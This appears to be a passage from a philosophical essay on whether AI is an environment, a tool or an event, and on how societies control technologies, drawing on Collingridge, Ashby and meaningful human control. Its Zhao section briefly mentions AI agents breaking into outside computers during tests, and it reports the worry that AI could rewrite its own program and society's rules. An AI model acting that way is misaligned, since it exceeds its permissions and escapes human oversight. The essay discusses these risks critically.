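Ellul's television viewer suggests that a technology counts as surroundings when people can't avoid it. This test reverses one of the conditions for being a tool, that users can give it up at a loss they can bear. McLuhan's fish suggests a second test, that people don't notice the technology, but this is weak by itself because a carpenter at work hardly notices the hammer. Postman's blacksmith suggests a third, that the technology can affect people who don't use it. Haff's point that people are parts of the system suggests a last test, which can mean either that nobody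 lives beyond the technology's reach or that nobody can judge it without relying on it. The second meaning is the important one for anyone who hopes to govern a technology.

| | Car | Electricity | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable at reasonable cost | Depends on the place | Yes, where there is a grid | Yes, in a literate society |
| Unnoticed in normal use | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Changes non-users' options | Yes | Yes | Yes |
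| No position outside it | No | Only physically | Nearly |

The car is an environment for only some people. A parent in a suburb without buses can hardly avoid driving, while somebody in central Amsterdam can go years without a car. People notice traffic every day, though few think about how much of a street is parking space. The car also greatly affects people who don't use it. When most of a village drives to the supermarket, the village shop may close, and a neighbour without a car then has nowhere nearby to buy milk. But people can easily judge the car from outside, by visiting the car-free centre of Venice or closing a street to traffic for a summer.

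People hardly notice electricity until it fails. When the grid in Spain and Portugal collapsed on 28 April 2025, trains stopped, traffic lights went dark, and many people discovered that they had no cash. The engineers who restored the supply physically depended on the system themselves, since they needed electricity to restart it. They could still judge what had gone wrong, just as waterworks engineers can judge a fault in the supply they drink from.

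Writing comes closest to passing all four tests. Literate adults can't look at a familiar word without reading it. When Postman asked his students when the alphabet was invented, the question astonished them, as if he had asked when clouds were invented. People who cannot read still live under written laws. Even Plato's criticism of writing survives because he wrote it down. Yet a government can change this environment deliberately. In 1928 Turkey replaced the Arabic script with a Latin alphabet, and within months it made the new letters compulsory in newspapers and public offices. Most Turks today cannot read what their great-grandparents wrote, but the reform shows that writing, like the water supply, can be an environment and still be under some control.

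### Sacasas and his readers

Sacasas claims that AI is an environment even for people who use it carefully. His main evidence is nearly twenty years of smartphones and social media, which he believes reshaped even the most vigilant users. He also quotes a reader who works at a company of 600,000 people and reports that the teams using AI most carefully are losing the ability to tell a good option from a merely safe one.

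Sacasas takes a more precise argument from the writer Charley Johnson, who says that people can reject every suggestion a chatbot makes and still reach a result they would not have reached alone. If a journalist asks for five headlines, rejects them all and writes a sixth, the five may still have limited what she considered. Asking the chatbot for objections to its own suggestions would not help, because she might accept those just as uncritically.

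This effect is plausible, but a human editor with five dull headlines could influence her in the same way. AI is new in that a few systems make suggestions to hundreds of millions of people, so many of them may drift in the same direction. One reader of The Convivial Society, Sacasas's newsletter, similarly observes that AI can feel like a tool to each person who uses it, and suspects that its effects are easier to see in what people do together.

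Another reader finds a contradiction in the essay. Sacasas recommends a kind of ascetic training, in which people discipline their perception to notice what technology does to them. But training can't help if AI deforms even the most disciplined users, and if it does help, it teaches people what to refuse and when, which is a way of using AI wisely. This objection succeeds against the essay as written. McLuhan, whom Sacasas quotes with approval, is closer to the reader here. In Norden's *Playboy Interview*, McLuhan calls even cataclysmic changes of environment morally neutral in themselves and says their consequences will depend on how people perceive and react to them.

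Sacasas could make the weaker claim that careful use helps less than people expect. That would be reasonable, since a careful user of AI can check an answer before relying on it but cannot stop an employer from expecting everyone to work at the speed of a chatbot.

### How far AI passes

OpenAI puts its weekly users at 1.2 billion, or roughly one person in seven. In July 2026, 22% of US firms told the Census Bureau they were using AI. Both numbers are large for a technology this new, but most people and most US firms evidently still don't use it, or believe they don't. The figure for firms probably understates how many workers are affected, because a two-person garage counts as much as a bank with thousands of employees.

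Neither figure measures how hard AI is to avoid. A plumber or a retired teacher who uses a chatbot every week to plan dinners could give it up without much trouble. A programmer whose employer sets deadlines on the assumption that everyone uses AI would have to change jobs to avoid it. Job applicants who never use AI themselves may still be unable to avoid it if the companies they apply to use it to sort CVs. AI therefore meets the test of avoidance in some occupations and in some dealings with large organisations, but not yet for people in general.

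Whether AI goes unnoticed depends on the kind of AI. Most customers don't think about spam filters or the programs that check card payments for fraud, but people argue about chatbots constantly and usually know when they are using one. One of The Convivial Society's readers complains that "AI" covers both small single-purpose programs and large language models. The complaint is fair, and it is a problem for Sacasas because the systems that worry Sacasas most are not the ones that best fit McLuhan's description. He could answer that people notice the chatbot but not its effect on their judgement, but then users' own reports could not confirm that effect.

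AI most clearly fits the description of technology as surroundings in its effects on people who don't use it, at least where the work consists of producing or assessing text. A translator who refuses to use AI still has to negotiate with clients who know what a machine translation costs. An editor at a small magazine may receive far more submissions because a story now takes minutes to generate, and a writer who works without AI then waits longer for a reply. People whose work involves little text, such as shepherds, may feel very little of this so far.

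AI is not yet an environment, if an environment is something no one can stand outside. Nearly everyone over twenty learned to read, argue and write before chatbots were common, and can compare working with and without them. Researchers can still find people who rarely use AI, and libraries are full of books written without language models. This may change as more schools adopt chatbots, because young adults who learned to write without them will become harder to find unless some schools deliberately keep teaching that way.

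## What it means to call AI an event

An event, such as a wedding, takes place, whereas an environment lasts. An AI system also lasts. If a company switches a chatbot on in March and off in June, the chatbot exists during those months rather than occurring. Taken literally, "AI is an event" is therefore what the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), called a category mistake. His example was a visitor who has seen all the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is.

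A more charitable reading is that the *arrival* of AI is an event, which is compatible with AI being a tool. The hammer is a tool, and its arrival was presumably an event for people who had been using stones.

Anyone who calls AI an event should be able to say roughly when it arrived. Researchers gave the field its name in the mid-1950s. Rees has in mind the neural networks that became prominent in the early 2010s. Hui (2023), in *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines*, starts from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, after which some universities immediately banned students from writing essays with it and newspaper columnists announced the end of education. OpenAI had already been selling programmers access to an earlier language model, GPT-3, for about two years, so the launch is a better date for when the public noticed the technology than for when it became possible.

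### From Heidegger to the Bastille

Heidegger gave *Ereignis*, the ordinary German word for an event, his own meaning. Grollo, in *Thinking the event*, cites a marginal note in which Heidegger calls it the guiding word of his thinking since 1936. That year he began *Contributions to Philosophy*, which appeared in 1989, after his death. The blog enowning (2011) reproduces a passage from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that lists English translations of the word, including "event", "appropriation" and "enowning". According to this passage, Heidegger came to see the history of being as a series of such events, which affect how people make religious, political and philosophical sense of things.

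Scholars disagree about whether Ereignis happens at a particular time. Thomas Sheehan argues in *Facticity and Ereignis* that it means a relation between people and meaning that must exist before anything can make sense. If he is right, nothing that happened in 2012 or 2022 could be an Ereignis. If the encyclopedia is right, a new age could begin, but Heidegger would probably have placed AI in the age of enframing, which he thought had begun centuries ago. Neither reading gives much support for citing Heidegger to call AI an event.

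In *Being and Event* (1988), the French philosopher Alain Badiou starts from the idea that every social order counts some things and overlooks others. For example, a government that counts residents by their papers has no category for undocumented workers who have lived in the city for years. An event, in Badiou's sense, is a break that begins with what the order does not count. He uses set theory to describe it as a set *e* whose members are the elements of the place where the break began, together with *e* itself. The standard axioms forbid a set from being a member of itself. Badiou welcomes this result because he thinks no description of the existing order can establish that an event took place. People have to decide that it did and then work out the consequences in what they do, which he calls *fidelity*.

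Badiou recognises events only in politics, science, art and love, so a new machine is not an event in his sense, although a scientific discovery behind it might be. One difficulty for his account is that people can reorganise their lives around a break that never happened, and to them it will feel just like fidelity to a real event. In *Ethics* (1993), he calls the Nazi seizure of power an imitation of an event because it was addressed to one people only, whereas a real event concerns everyone. This test doesn't help with AI, since its keenest promoters and its most frightened critics both say that it concerns everyone.

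Claude Romano, a French philosopher of a later generation, is more interested in what happens to a single person. In *Event and Time*, Staiti (2014) quotes his definition of an event as something that alters some of a person's possibilities and thereby "reconfigures the possible in totality". When a woman's husband dies, she loses the person she talked to at breakfast, but she may also lose her plans for retirement and her reason for living in that town. In *There is*, Renaudie explains that Romano contrasts events with facts, which we can trace to their causes. An event always happens to somebody, who can neither anticipate nor control it. In a summary of Romano (2016), his translator Shane Mackinlay adds that a mere occurrence realises a possibility the person already had, while an event introduces radically new ones. Romano also holds that people recognise an event as such only in retrospect.

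Romano's chief example is birth, but Renaudie objects that a birth is an event for the parents and not for the child, who cannot experience it and later knows it as a date on an identity card. The objection is a good one, and it suggests that anyone who calls AI an event should say for whom. AI may have changed everything planned by a court interpreter who sees her profession disappearing, while her neighbour, a gardener, may have noticed only that the seed company's website now has a chatbot.

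In "Historical Events as Transformations of Structures" (1996), the American historian William Sewell defines a historical event as a branching sequence of occurrences that contemporaries find remarkable and that lastingly changes the structures of a society. Researchers can use documents to check whether something fits this definition. Sewell's example is the taking of the Bastille. On 14 July 1789, Parisians who had seized muskets that morning went to the Bastille, a royal fortress and prison, to get gunpowder. After several hours of fighting, the garrison surrendered and the crowd killed the fortress's governor.

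France had seen riots before, and the news dismayed the deputies of the National Assembly at Versailles. But the king then withdrew his troops from around Paris and visited the city. Over the following days, the deputies began to describe the attack as an act of the sovereign people against despotism. Sewell argues that they were inventing the modern idea of a revolution, in which a crowd's violence can express the will of the people and give a new government its authority. He treats the event as a sequence that included the fighting, the king's retreat and the speeches, and in which people could have acted differently at each stage.

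Together these accounts suggest four tests of an event in the strong sense:

- *Surprise*: nobody could have foreseen it in the terms then available.
- *Permanence*: nobody can undo it.
- *New possibilities*: it changes what people can do or think.
- *Hindsight*: people recognise it for what it was only afterwards.

Sewell's definition seems to conflict with the test of hindsight, because he requires contemporaries to notice the event. The storming of the Bastille satisfies both, since all of Paris heard the cannon but no one saw a revolution in it until days later. It also passes the test of permanence, even though the old royal family regained the throne in 1814, because the restored king had to grant a constitution and could not govern as his brother had before 1789.

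### The printing press and the atomic bomb

Elizabeth Eisenstein's *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) makes the best-known case that printing was a break with the past. Scribes introduced new errors each time they copied a text, whereas a printer could correct the mistakes of one edition in the next. Scholars in distant cities could discuss the same page of the same book. An astronomer such as Tycho Brahe could compare rival tables of the planets and see where they disagreed with each other and with his own observations. Eisenstein thought this reliability, more than the number of books, made modern science possible.

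Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that the press itself did not make books reliable. Early printers pirated one another's work, and copies from a single edition often differed. According to Johns, a pirated version of Luther's German Bible appeared before the authorised one. In his view, readers learned to trust printed books because booksellers, authors, learned societies and lawmakers spent generations making them trustworthy.

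Johns's evidence shows that the change took a long time and that people had to bring it about, not that printing changed little. This suggests that the arrival of a technology can last for centuries. Printing clearly passes the tests of permanence and new possibilities. It does reasonably well on surprise, since early printers advertised their work as a new way of writing. It also passes the test of hindsight. In 1492 the German abbot Johannes Trithemius was still advising monks to copy books by hand, because he expected parchment to outlast printed paper. Francis Bacon did not name printing, gunpowder and the compass as three inventions that had changed the world until 1620, more than a century and a half after Gutenberg's Bible.

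The atomic bomb was also an event, if any invention was. The German philosopher Günther Anders believed that a new age began on 6 August 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima. People had always known that each of them would die, but from then on humanity could destroy itself. Anders also described a gap between what people can make and what they can imagine. A pilot who can picture one dead child and grieve for it cannot picture a hundred thousand dead or grieve for them in proportion.

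Yet the bomb does badly on two of the four tests. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, and Leo Szilard had read the book before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. People didn't need much hindsight either, because newspapers were announcing an atomic age within days of Hiroshima. Anders would say that the newspapers used the phrase without understanding it, and his long essay on the bomb did not appear until 1956. But even on his account, anyone could see at once that something enormous had happened.

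The bomb easily passes the other two tests. South Africa dismantled all its nuclear weapons, and the world's total has fallen from about 70,000 in the 1980s to about 12,000, but nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build them. So an event does not have to be a surprise, and people can sometimes recognise one without hindsight. The tests of permanence and new possibilities matter most, and an event must pass both, since breaking a vase is permanent but opens no new possibilities.

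### Rees on humans and machines

Rees's case that AI is an event rests on new possibilities, and specifically on what people can think. His argument has five steps.

1. Since the 1630s, Europeans have divided humans, who have intelligence and an inner life, from machines, which are closed and fully determined.
2. Modern ideas of what is special about humans, such as creativity, freedom and language, depend on this division.
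3. Earlier machines fitted it. Even the AI programs of the twentieth century could only follow rules that engineers had written, so they were tools.
4. Neural networks learn for themselves and can deal with situations they have never met. They have a kind of intelligence and agency without being alive.
5. They therefore fit on neither side of the division, and the ideas that depend on it no longer work.

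The best evidence for Rees comes from the period when he says the division began. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes wrote that a machine might utter words but could never arrange them to answer whatever anyone said to it. He thought that even the dullest person could do this, and he proposed it as a way to tell humans from machines. Chatbots now do it routinely, so one of the founding tests of the modern division no longer works.

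Rees exaggerates how firmly modern people believed in the division. Thomas Hobbes described reasoning as a kind of calculation in 1651, and the French doctor Julien Offray de La Mettrie published *Man a Machine* in 1747. Rees also says that people introduced concepts such as politics and truth to express what distinguishes humans from machines, but the Greeks were discussing both two thousand years before Descartes. He may be making the more limited claim that these words took on new meanings in the modern period.

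His description of the machines is also too neat. Not every earlier machine was limited to what its maker had put into it. In 1959 the American engineer Arthur Samuel reported on a program that had learned to play draughts better than he could. Rees himself says that today's networks cannot revise what they have learned once their training is over. He also credits them with the beginnings of a sense of truth, arguing that truths fit together while every error is different. But many people repeat the same errors. Millions have repeated the false claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, so a network that learns from their writing will be trained on a great deal of apparent support for it.

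A case that fits no existing category also doesn't by itself show that an epoch has ended. When the first platypus skins reached Britain in the 1790s, zoologists suspected a hoax. They later had to accept that a mammal could lay eggs, so they changed their definition of a mammal, and zoology went on much as before. AI could be a similar case. In March 2025, for example, a US appeals court ruled that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright, and the judges had no trouble applying the old division between humans and machines. Rees might answer that courts are slow and that this division will look odd to a later generation. He may be right, but then his own claim must also be judged in hindsight, and it is too early to do that.

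Rees himself wavers on whether AI is already an event. He calls it a philosophical event in the present tense, but when his interviewer asks whether it will matter as much as writing did, he replies that it will if we are lucky. Following the classicist Bruno Snell, he observes that Homer had several words for what goes on inside a person but none for the mind itself, and that the Greeks developed a vocabulary for inner life only as they took up writing. He hopes AI will similarly let people think thoughts nobody could have had before.

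The board game Go provides some evidence for this. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play hardly changed for decades, then rose after programs began to beat the best humans. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before. They learned from the programs, so AI did change what was thinkable for them. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a new opening is a much smaller change than a new idea of what a mind is.

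### Zhao's warning and Virilio's shipwreck

The Chinese philosopher Zhao Tingyang is more alarmed than Rees, and the event he describes lies in the future. Zhou reports in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, a review of Zhao's 2022 book, that Zhao sees humanity facing a new "ontological event" because AI's existence could endanger humanity's, a danger he calls "de-existence". He thinks present-day AI lacks subjectivity and cannot deal properly with questions about itself or about infinity. In his view, the danger will come if a system gains self-consciousness and free will, because it could then rewrite its own program and the rules of society to suit itself.

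Zhao's boundary is hard to locate in practice. A chatbot asked for the last digit of pi will correctly answer that there isn't one, though Zhao could reply that it is only repeating what mathematicians have written. It is also doubtful that only a self-conscious machine could be dangerous. AI agents have already broken into outside companies' computers during tests, and this can be explained without supposing that they were conscious. Zhao's argument therefore supports the claim that a certain kind of AI would be an event in the strong sense, but it does not show that the AI people use now is one.

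Yang takes a similar position. He opposes picturing AI as a ladder whose rungs include programmable computers, machine learning and instruction-tuned chatbots, with superintelligence at the top. He compares the development of AI to a rock that has cracks but has not yet split, and he expects superintelligence to make the cracks fully visible. Because the rock is still in one piece, his comparison is compatible with the view that the development of AI has been continuous so far.

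The French writer Paul Virilio would have looked for the event in what goes wrong. In *The Original Accident* (2005), he wrote that "to invent the sailing ship or steamer is to invent the shipwreck". In the same way, the train brought derailments and the nuclear power station brought meltdowns. His point is that nobody could be shipwrecked before there were ships, so the first ship changed what could happen to people, even if it never sank. He organised an exhibition on the subject in Paris in 2002 and called it *Ce qui arrive*, or "what happens".

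Virilio's thesis that each technology brings its own kind of accident is plausible, but it applies to every invention. It is more useful to ask which accident is specific to AI. One candidate is a 2023 incident in which two New York lawyers submitted a court filing that cited six cases ChatGPT had made up. Lawyers had misquoted cases before, but no earlier tool could supply a complete set of judgments, with judges' names and docket numbers, for cases that had never existed.

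Virilio also predicted what he called the integral accident, which happens everywhere at once because everyone uses the same system. One has already occurred without AI. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and grounded flights on several continents. If a few AI models come to do the work of thousands of offices, a single flaw in one of them could have a similar reach. Virilio wanted a museum of accidents so that people could study old disasters and prepare for new ones, as shipowners did when they added lifeboats. Such preparation makes an accident less of a surprise.

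### Steady progress and sudden scores

Claims about a break in AI are partly claims about speed, which we can check. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. An earlier Epoch article, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, gives about 15 points a year from April 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, which is close to the same pace, so there is no sign of a leap in these figures.

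A single test can give the opposite impression. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, game-like puzzles without instructions, so players have to work out the goal. Humans can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), the best AI score was 0.5%. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from the foundation, reports that Astra reached 62.7% in September under the standard conditions that allow a fair comparison. In six months, AI went from failing almost completely to solving most of the test, while the general index rose at its usual rate.

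Arithmetic shows how both can be true. If a task takes 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the task in about 0.5% of attempts (0.9 to the power of 50 is about 0.005). A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed in about 61% of attempts. If the rate of mistakes halves every two months, getting from the first system to the second takes less than seven months, with no sudden improvement. Many long tasks have this structure, although ARC Prize scores its puzzles differently because it also considers how many moves a player needs.

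In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) concluded that the sudden leaps in ability seen as models grow larger are an illusion. Performance on long sums jumped when they counted only completely correct answers, but improved gradually when they gave credit for each correct digit. This is a good reason not to infer a hidden change inside a model from a jump in its score. But the jump is real for an accountant, who has no use for a sum with nine correct digits out of ten. Similarly, a river can rise steadily all day and flood a street only when it tops the embankment.

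The scores also depend on things other than the model. On the day Astra reached 62.7%, it scored 99.9% when it ran with additional software that OpenAI had designed to manage its working memory. The index is steady partly because of how Epoch constructs it, and there is no reason why equal steps on the scale should have equal effects on people's lives. It has not always been steady, either, as Epoch estimates that the best score has grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. The public's sense of a break evidently doesn't follow the index, since many people remember the launch of ChatGPT but few outside the field could say what happened in April 2024.

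These measurements bear mainly on the test of surprise. Someone who extended Epoch's line in 2024 could have predicted roughly how capable the best system would be in 2026, but would have struggled to name the tasks it would suddenly be able to do. People foresaw AI in outline much earlier. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that within about fifty years a computer would often pass for a human in a five-minute typed conversation. Hardly anyone expected engineers to get there by training a program to predict the next word. AI, like the bomb, is therefore more surprising in its method than in its existence.

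AI meets the criterion of permanence better. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have already downloaded, and the methods for building more are in published papers. AI has also changed what is possible for Go players and interpreters, and perhaps for anyone who has to judge a student's ability from an essay. Rees and the defenders of AI as a normal technology disagree about whether it has changed what is possible for people in general. The curves cannot settle this, because a change in how people understand themselves could follow a smooth curve as easily as a steep one.

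### Who made it happen

The most serious objection to calling AI an event is political, because the sentence "AI has arrived" leaves out the people responsible. Executives at OpenAI chose the day of ChatGPT's release, and other companies then decided to hurry out their own chatbots. When Arsena writes that AI is a form that questions us before we can question it, she describes a real experience, since many teachers in the winter of 2022 faced questions about homework that they hadn't chosen to ask. But people in San Francisco had decided that teachers would face those questions in the middle of a school year.

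Durnev (2024) observes in *An Event in the Digital Age* that when somebody makes a picture or a text with a neural network, it is hard to tell which part of the result is due to the person and which to the program. He therefore recommends treating the two as one hybrid actor and the result as an event in which the boundaries between actors blur. This may be a fair description of how some pictures are made, but it would be a poor guide to responsibility, because a patient who gets the wrong diagnosis from a doctor and a program needs to know whom to complain to. The law can answer that question without separating their contributions. After a plane crash, for instance, the airline owes the victims' families compensation, however much the pilot, the autopilot or the weather contributed.

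A related worry is fatalism, the belief that things will turn out the same whatever anyone does. It applies most to Heidegger's account of Ereignis. Vallega-Neu explains that nobody can enter into Ereignis by an act of will, and that the moods that prepare people for it belong to an age rather than an individual. A citizen who thought of AI this way would have little reason to write to her member of parliament about it. The worry is reasonable, but there seems to be no good evidence on whether the word "event" makes people passive.

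The other thinkers reply that an event can call for a response, and none of them is a fatalist. In Badiou's account, there is no event unless people act on it. According to *The Risk and Rhythm of Ipseity*, a 2010 review of Romano's *Event and World*, Romano holds that to be a self is to be able to respond when events rearrange one's world, and that despair is the loss of that ability. Anders campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades after writing that Hiroshima had begun a new age. Zhao calls AI an ontological event and immediately asks how to prevent it. He wants advanced systems to have a built-in self-destruct mechanism, and a world authority strong enough to stop dangerous research. Rees wants philosophers and artists to go into the laboratories and help decide what AI becomes.

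This reply answers the charge of fatalism better than it answers the complaint about missing decision-makers. People also respond to earthquakes, often admirably, without asking who caused them. Someone who thinks only about how to respond to AI has already accepted its release as a fact of nature. Renaudie's remark about birth suggests a way to keep both sides in view. The launch of a new model can be an event for an interpreter, who could neither foresee nor prevent it, and only a calendar item for a product manager, who could have done both.

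## What it means for a society to control a technology

Whether "people" control AI depends partly on whether we mean the product manager or the interpreter. It also depends on what control is, which engineers have clearly defined for simple machines.

### From the thermostat to the legislature

A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees. To do this, it needs a goal (the temperature somebody chose on the dial), a measurement of how warm the room is, and a means of correction (the switch that turns the heating on and off). If any of the three is missing, there is no control. During a power cut, for example, the thermometer still works, but the switch can't turn on the heating, so the room gets cold.

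Berrisford points out in *Ashby's law of requisite variety* that a thermostat with a scale from 0 to 100 distinguishes only two states of the room, because it can do only two things. A government that measures the pollution in every river but has no power to close a factory is in a similar position, since better measurements will not give it more ways to act.

Ashby's law, on which Haff relied, requires a controller to have enough responses to match the disturbances it faces. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives a fuller version:

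V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) the variety of the controller's responses, and V(E) the variety that remains in whatever the controller is trying to keep steady. K stands for *buffering*, meaning anything that absorbs disturbances before the controller has to act. Variety is measured on a logarithmic scale, so subtracting it means dividing the numbers of possibilities. With 12 disturbances and three responses, at least four results remain, as before. Thick walls that halve the number of disturbances reaching the room would lower that minimum to two.

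People often quote the law without K, but according to Principia Cybernetica that version does not hold in general. Its counterexample is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movements, yet usually finds food and avoids poison.

Buffering matters for societies because they can often build it without understanding everything that might go wrong. In 1979 part of the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted after its operators had misread the situation for hours. The reactor stood inside a thick containment building, and according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, so little radiation reached the public that the projected number of deaths is zero. The operators had lost control of the reactor for a time, but decisions other people had made years before protected the public.

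Controlling a technology includes deciding what goals it serves, and members of a society may disagree about those goals. Donatelli (2023), in *Intelligenza artificiale, democrazia e valori umanistici*, writes that AI in democratic countries answers to citizens' real needs and interests, and that public debate influences its direction. But he thinks the market interests of large companies set its goals, not shared democratic reflection. If he is right, some people do choose AI's goals, but most citizens have little say in the choice.

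We also have to decide who counts as part of the society. Residents of Punta Arenas in southern Chile were exposed to extra ultraviolet radiation because of chemicals that consumers in richer countries had used in spray cans and refrigerators. They had no vote in those countries and no way to avoid the sunlight. A definition that counted only buyers and manufacturers would have classed the technology as well controlled, because the products worked and customers were satisfied.

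A society controls a technology to the extent that it can set goals for it, find out what it is doing, and correct it in time. For this control to belong to the whole society, and not only to its government or largest companies, the people affected must also have some influence on the goals and some way to hold decision-makers accountable. An autocrat who shuts down the internet before an election has control in the engineer's sense, but the citizens who wanted to read the news have no control over it.

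Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), suggest that the word "control" may be as problematic as it is helpful, and note that people now speak more of "governance". Their hesitation is reasonable because, unlike a thermostat, a society has many goals, and they conflict. But a committee can take part in governance without changing anything, whereas "control" implies that its actions have an effect.

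### Collingridge's dilemma

A society may need decades to find out what a technology does. The British scholar David Collingridge built his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* around this delay. He thought that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them and can change the technology, and that they seldom meet both conditions at once. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes him as writing that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

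Collingridge's example is the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could predict smog or dependence on oil. Now everyone knows about these effects, but other things have come to depend on the car. A city that wants less traffic must deal with suburbs that have no shops and with schools that few children can walk to. Collingridge calls this growing interdependence *entrenchment*.

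Technology Liberation Front regards the dilemma as, in a sense, a restatement of the "pacing problem", the complaint that technology changes faster than law. The two are not quite the same, because even a parliament that could pass a law in an afternoon would not have known in 1908 what to put in it.

The history of leaded petrol suggests that ignorance is only sometimes the obstacle to controlling a technology. American companies began selling it in 1923. Several workers who made the additive died the following year, and in 1925 doctors warned a government conference that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. The industry was then two years old, and change would have been cheap. An official committee then found no good grounds for a ban, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021. Collingridge could answer that a warning is not yet proof, and that the committee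 did not know enough to justify a ban. That is partly true, but the companies also had a strong interest in keeping the standard of proof high.

Collingridge thought prediction hopeless, but he did not conclude that control is impossible. Because people cannot foresee their mistakes, he advised them to make decisions that are easy to correct, a quality he called *corrigibility*. A decision is highly corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and correct it at little cost. For example, a country that relies on many small power stations can replace a faulty design more easily than one that has put most of its money into a few very large ones.

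In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) objects that corrigibility costs money, and that someone who cannot predict harms cannot know how much to spend on it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. Croy adds that knowledge of a technology's effects is a matter of degree. People could say much more about the likely effects of an electric car in 1990 than about those of a petrol car in 1908, because they had already lived with cars, batteries and power stations. He therefore recommends that developers include at least some corrigible designs among those they pursue, but does not require every design to be corrigible.

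Croy's correction is sensible, but Collingridge has a partial answer. He thought people could judge a system's flexibility from the system itself. An engineer can tell that a dam will be harder to replace than a water pump without knowing which faults will appear in it. But Croy is right that she needs some idea of how likely and how serious the faults are to decide whether the extra flexibility is worth the trade-offs.

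*Social Control of Technological Risks* tests the dilemma against about forty years of experience and finds it real but much less disabling than it sounds. Knowledge of a technology's effects and control over it vary separately. A new industrial process may have predictable effects because it releases a pollutant that chemists have understood for a century. In aviation and nuclear power, the causes of a rare disaster are hard to calculate, but a small number of expert organisations run the systems and build in several layers of protection. Research is another favourable case because public agencies can withhold funding. In the 1970s biologists suspended some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then resumed them under stricter laboratory rules.

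Regulation of ordinary pollution usually arrives late and then catches up. The article cites estimates that pollution from American coal-fired power stations caused 23,600 deaths in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, after the government had tightened its rules. The late rules saved thousands of lives a year, but many people had already died because of the delay, so the estimates support both sides of the argument. The article acknowledges that catching up is good enough only if the damage can be reversed, since a collapsed ecosystem may not recover when the rules improve.

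According to the article, technologies are harder to control when their risks depend mainly on how people respond to them, or when the technologies are hard to define. It puts AI in the hard-to-define group, along with nanotechnology and cloning. A single name covers many different activities, so a law against "AI" might catch a harmless spam filter and miss a dangerous program that its maker calls something else.

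### Meaningful human control

Collingridge was writing about industries, but a similar question arises about a single machine that acts without step-by-step instructions. Diplomats and campaigners have asked for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves. The phrase was popular partly because nobody had defined it precisely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

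Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough for control. A soldier whose whole task is to press a button whenever a light goes on is in the loop, but she has neither the information nor the time to decide anything. They then draw on a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if it came from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these two requirements into conditions for machines and the organisations around them.

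The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons, even when circumstances change. One example given is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs and seemed to do it perfectly. It was actually detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It gave the right answers but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was not tracking what its users cared about.

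The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its weaknesses but think its use is the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. The condition fails because no one person understands both.

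On this account, a machine can be highly autonomous and still be under meaningful human control. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could meet the conditions if planners gave it a lane that cyclists never enter. The relevant reasons do not have to be the driver's, either. The car should obey traffic laws even if its passenger is late for work and wants it to run a red light.

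The definition's weak point is the word "relevant", since people disagree about which reasons are relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this and distinguish control from good conduct. They describe a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war to gain a military advantage. The weapon tracks her reasons and the attack traces back to her, so the weapon is under meaningful human control and she is guilty.

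Meaningful human control over every system would not give a society control over a technology. Each driver in Los Angeles in 1955 controlled a car well enough, but together the drivers produced smog that none of them wanted. Similarly, an AI company's products might track the company's reasons very closely even though most citizens would have chosen differently. Control over individual systems still matters, because a society will have trouble steering a technology if the machines do not do what anybody intended.

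### The responsibility gap

The tracing condition is partly a response to Andreas Matthias, who argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines undermine the traditional practice of holding a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. A machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither of them could have predicted, even in principle, and Matthias thinks it would be wrong to hold them responsible for such behaviour. Society must then either stop using these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody is responsible in the traditional sense.

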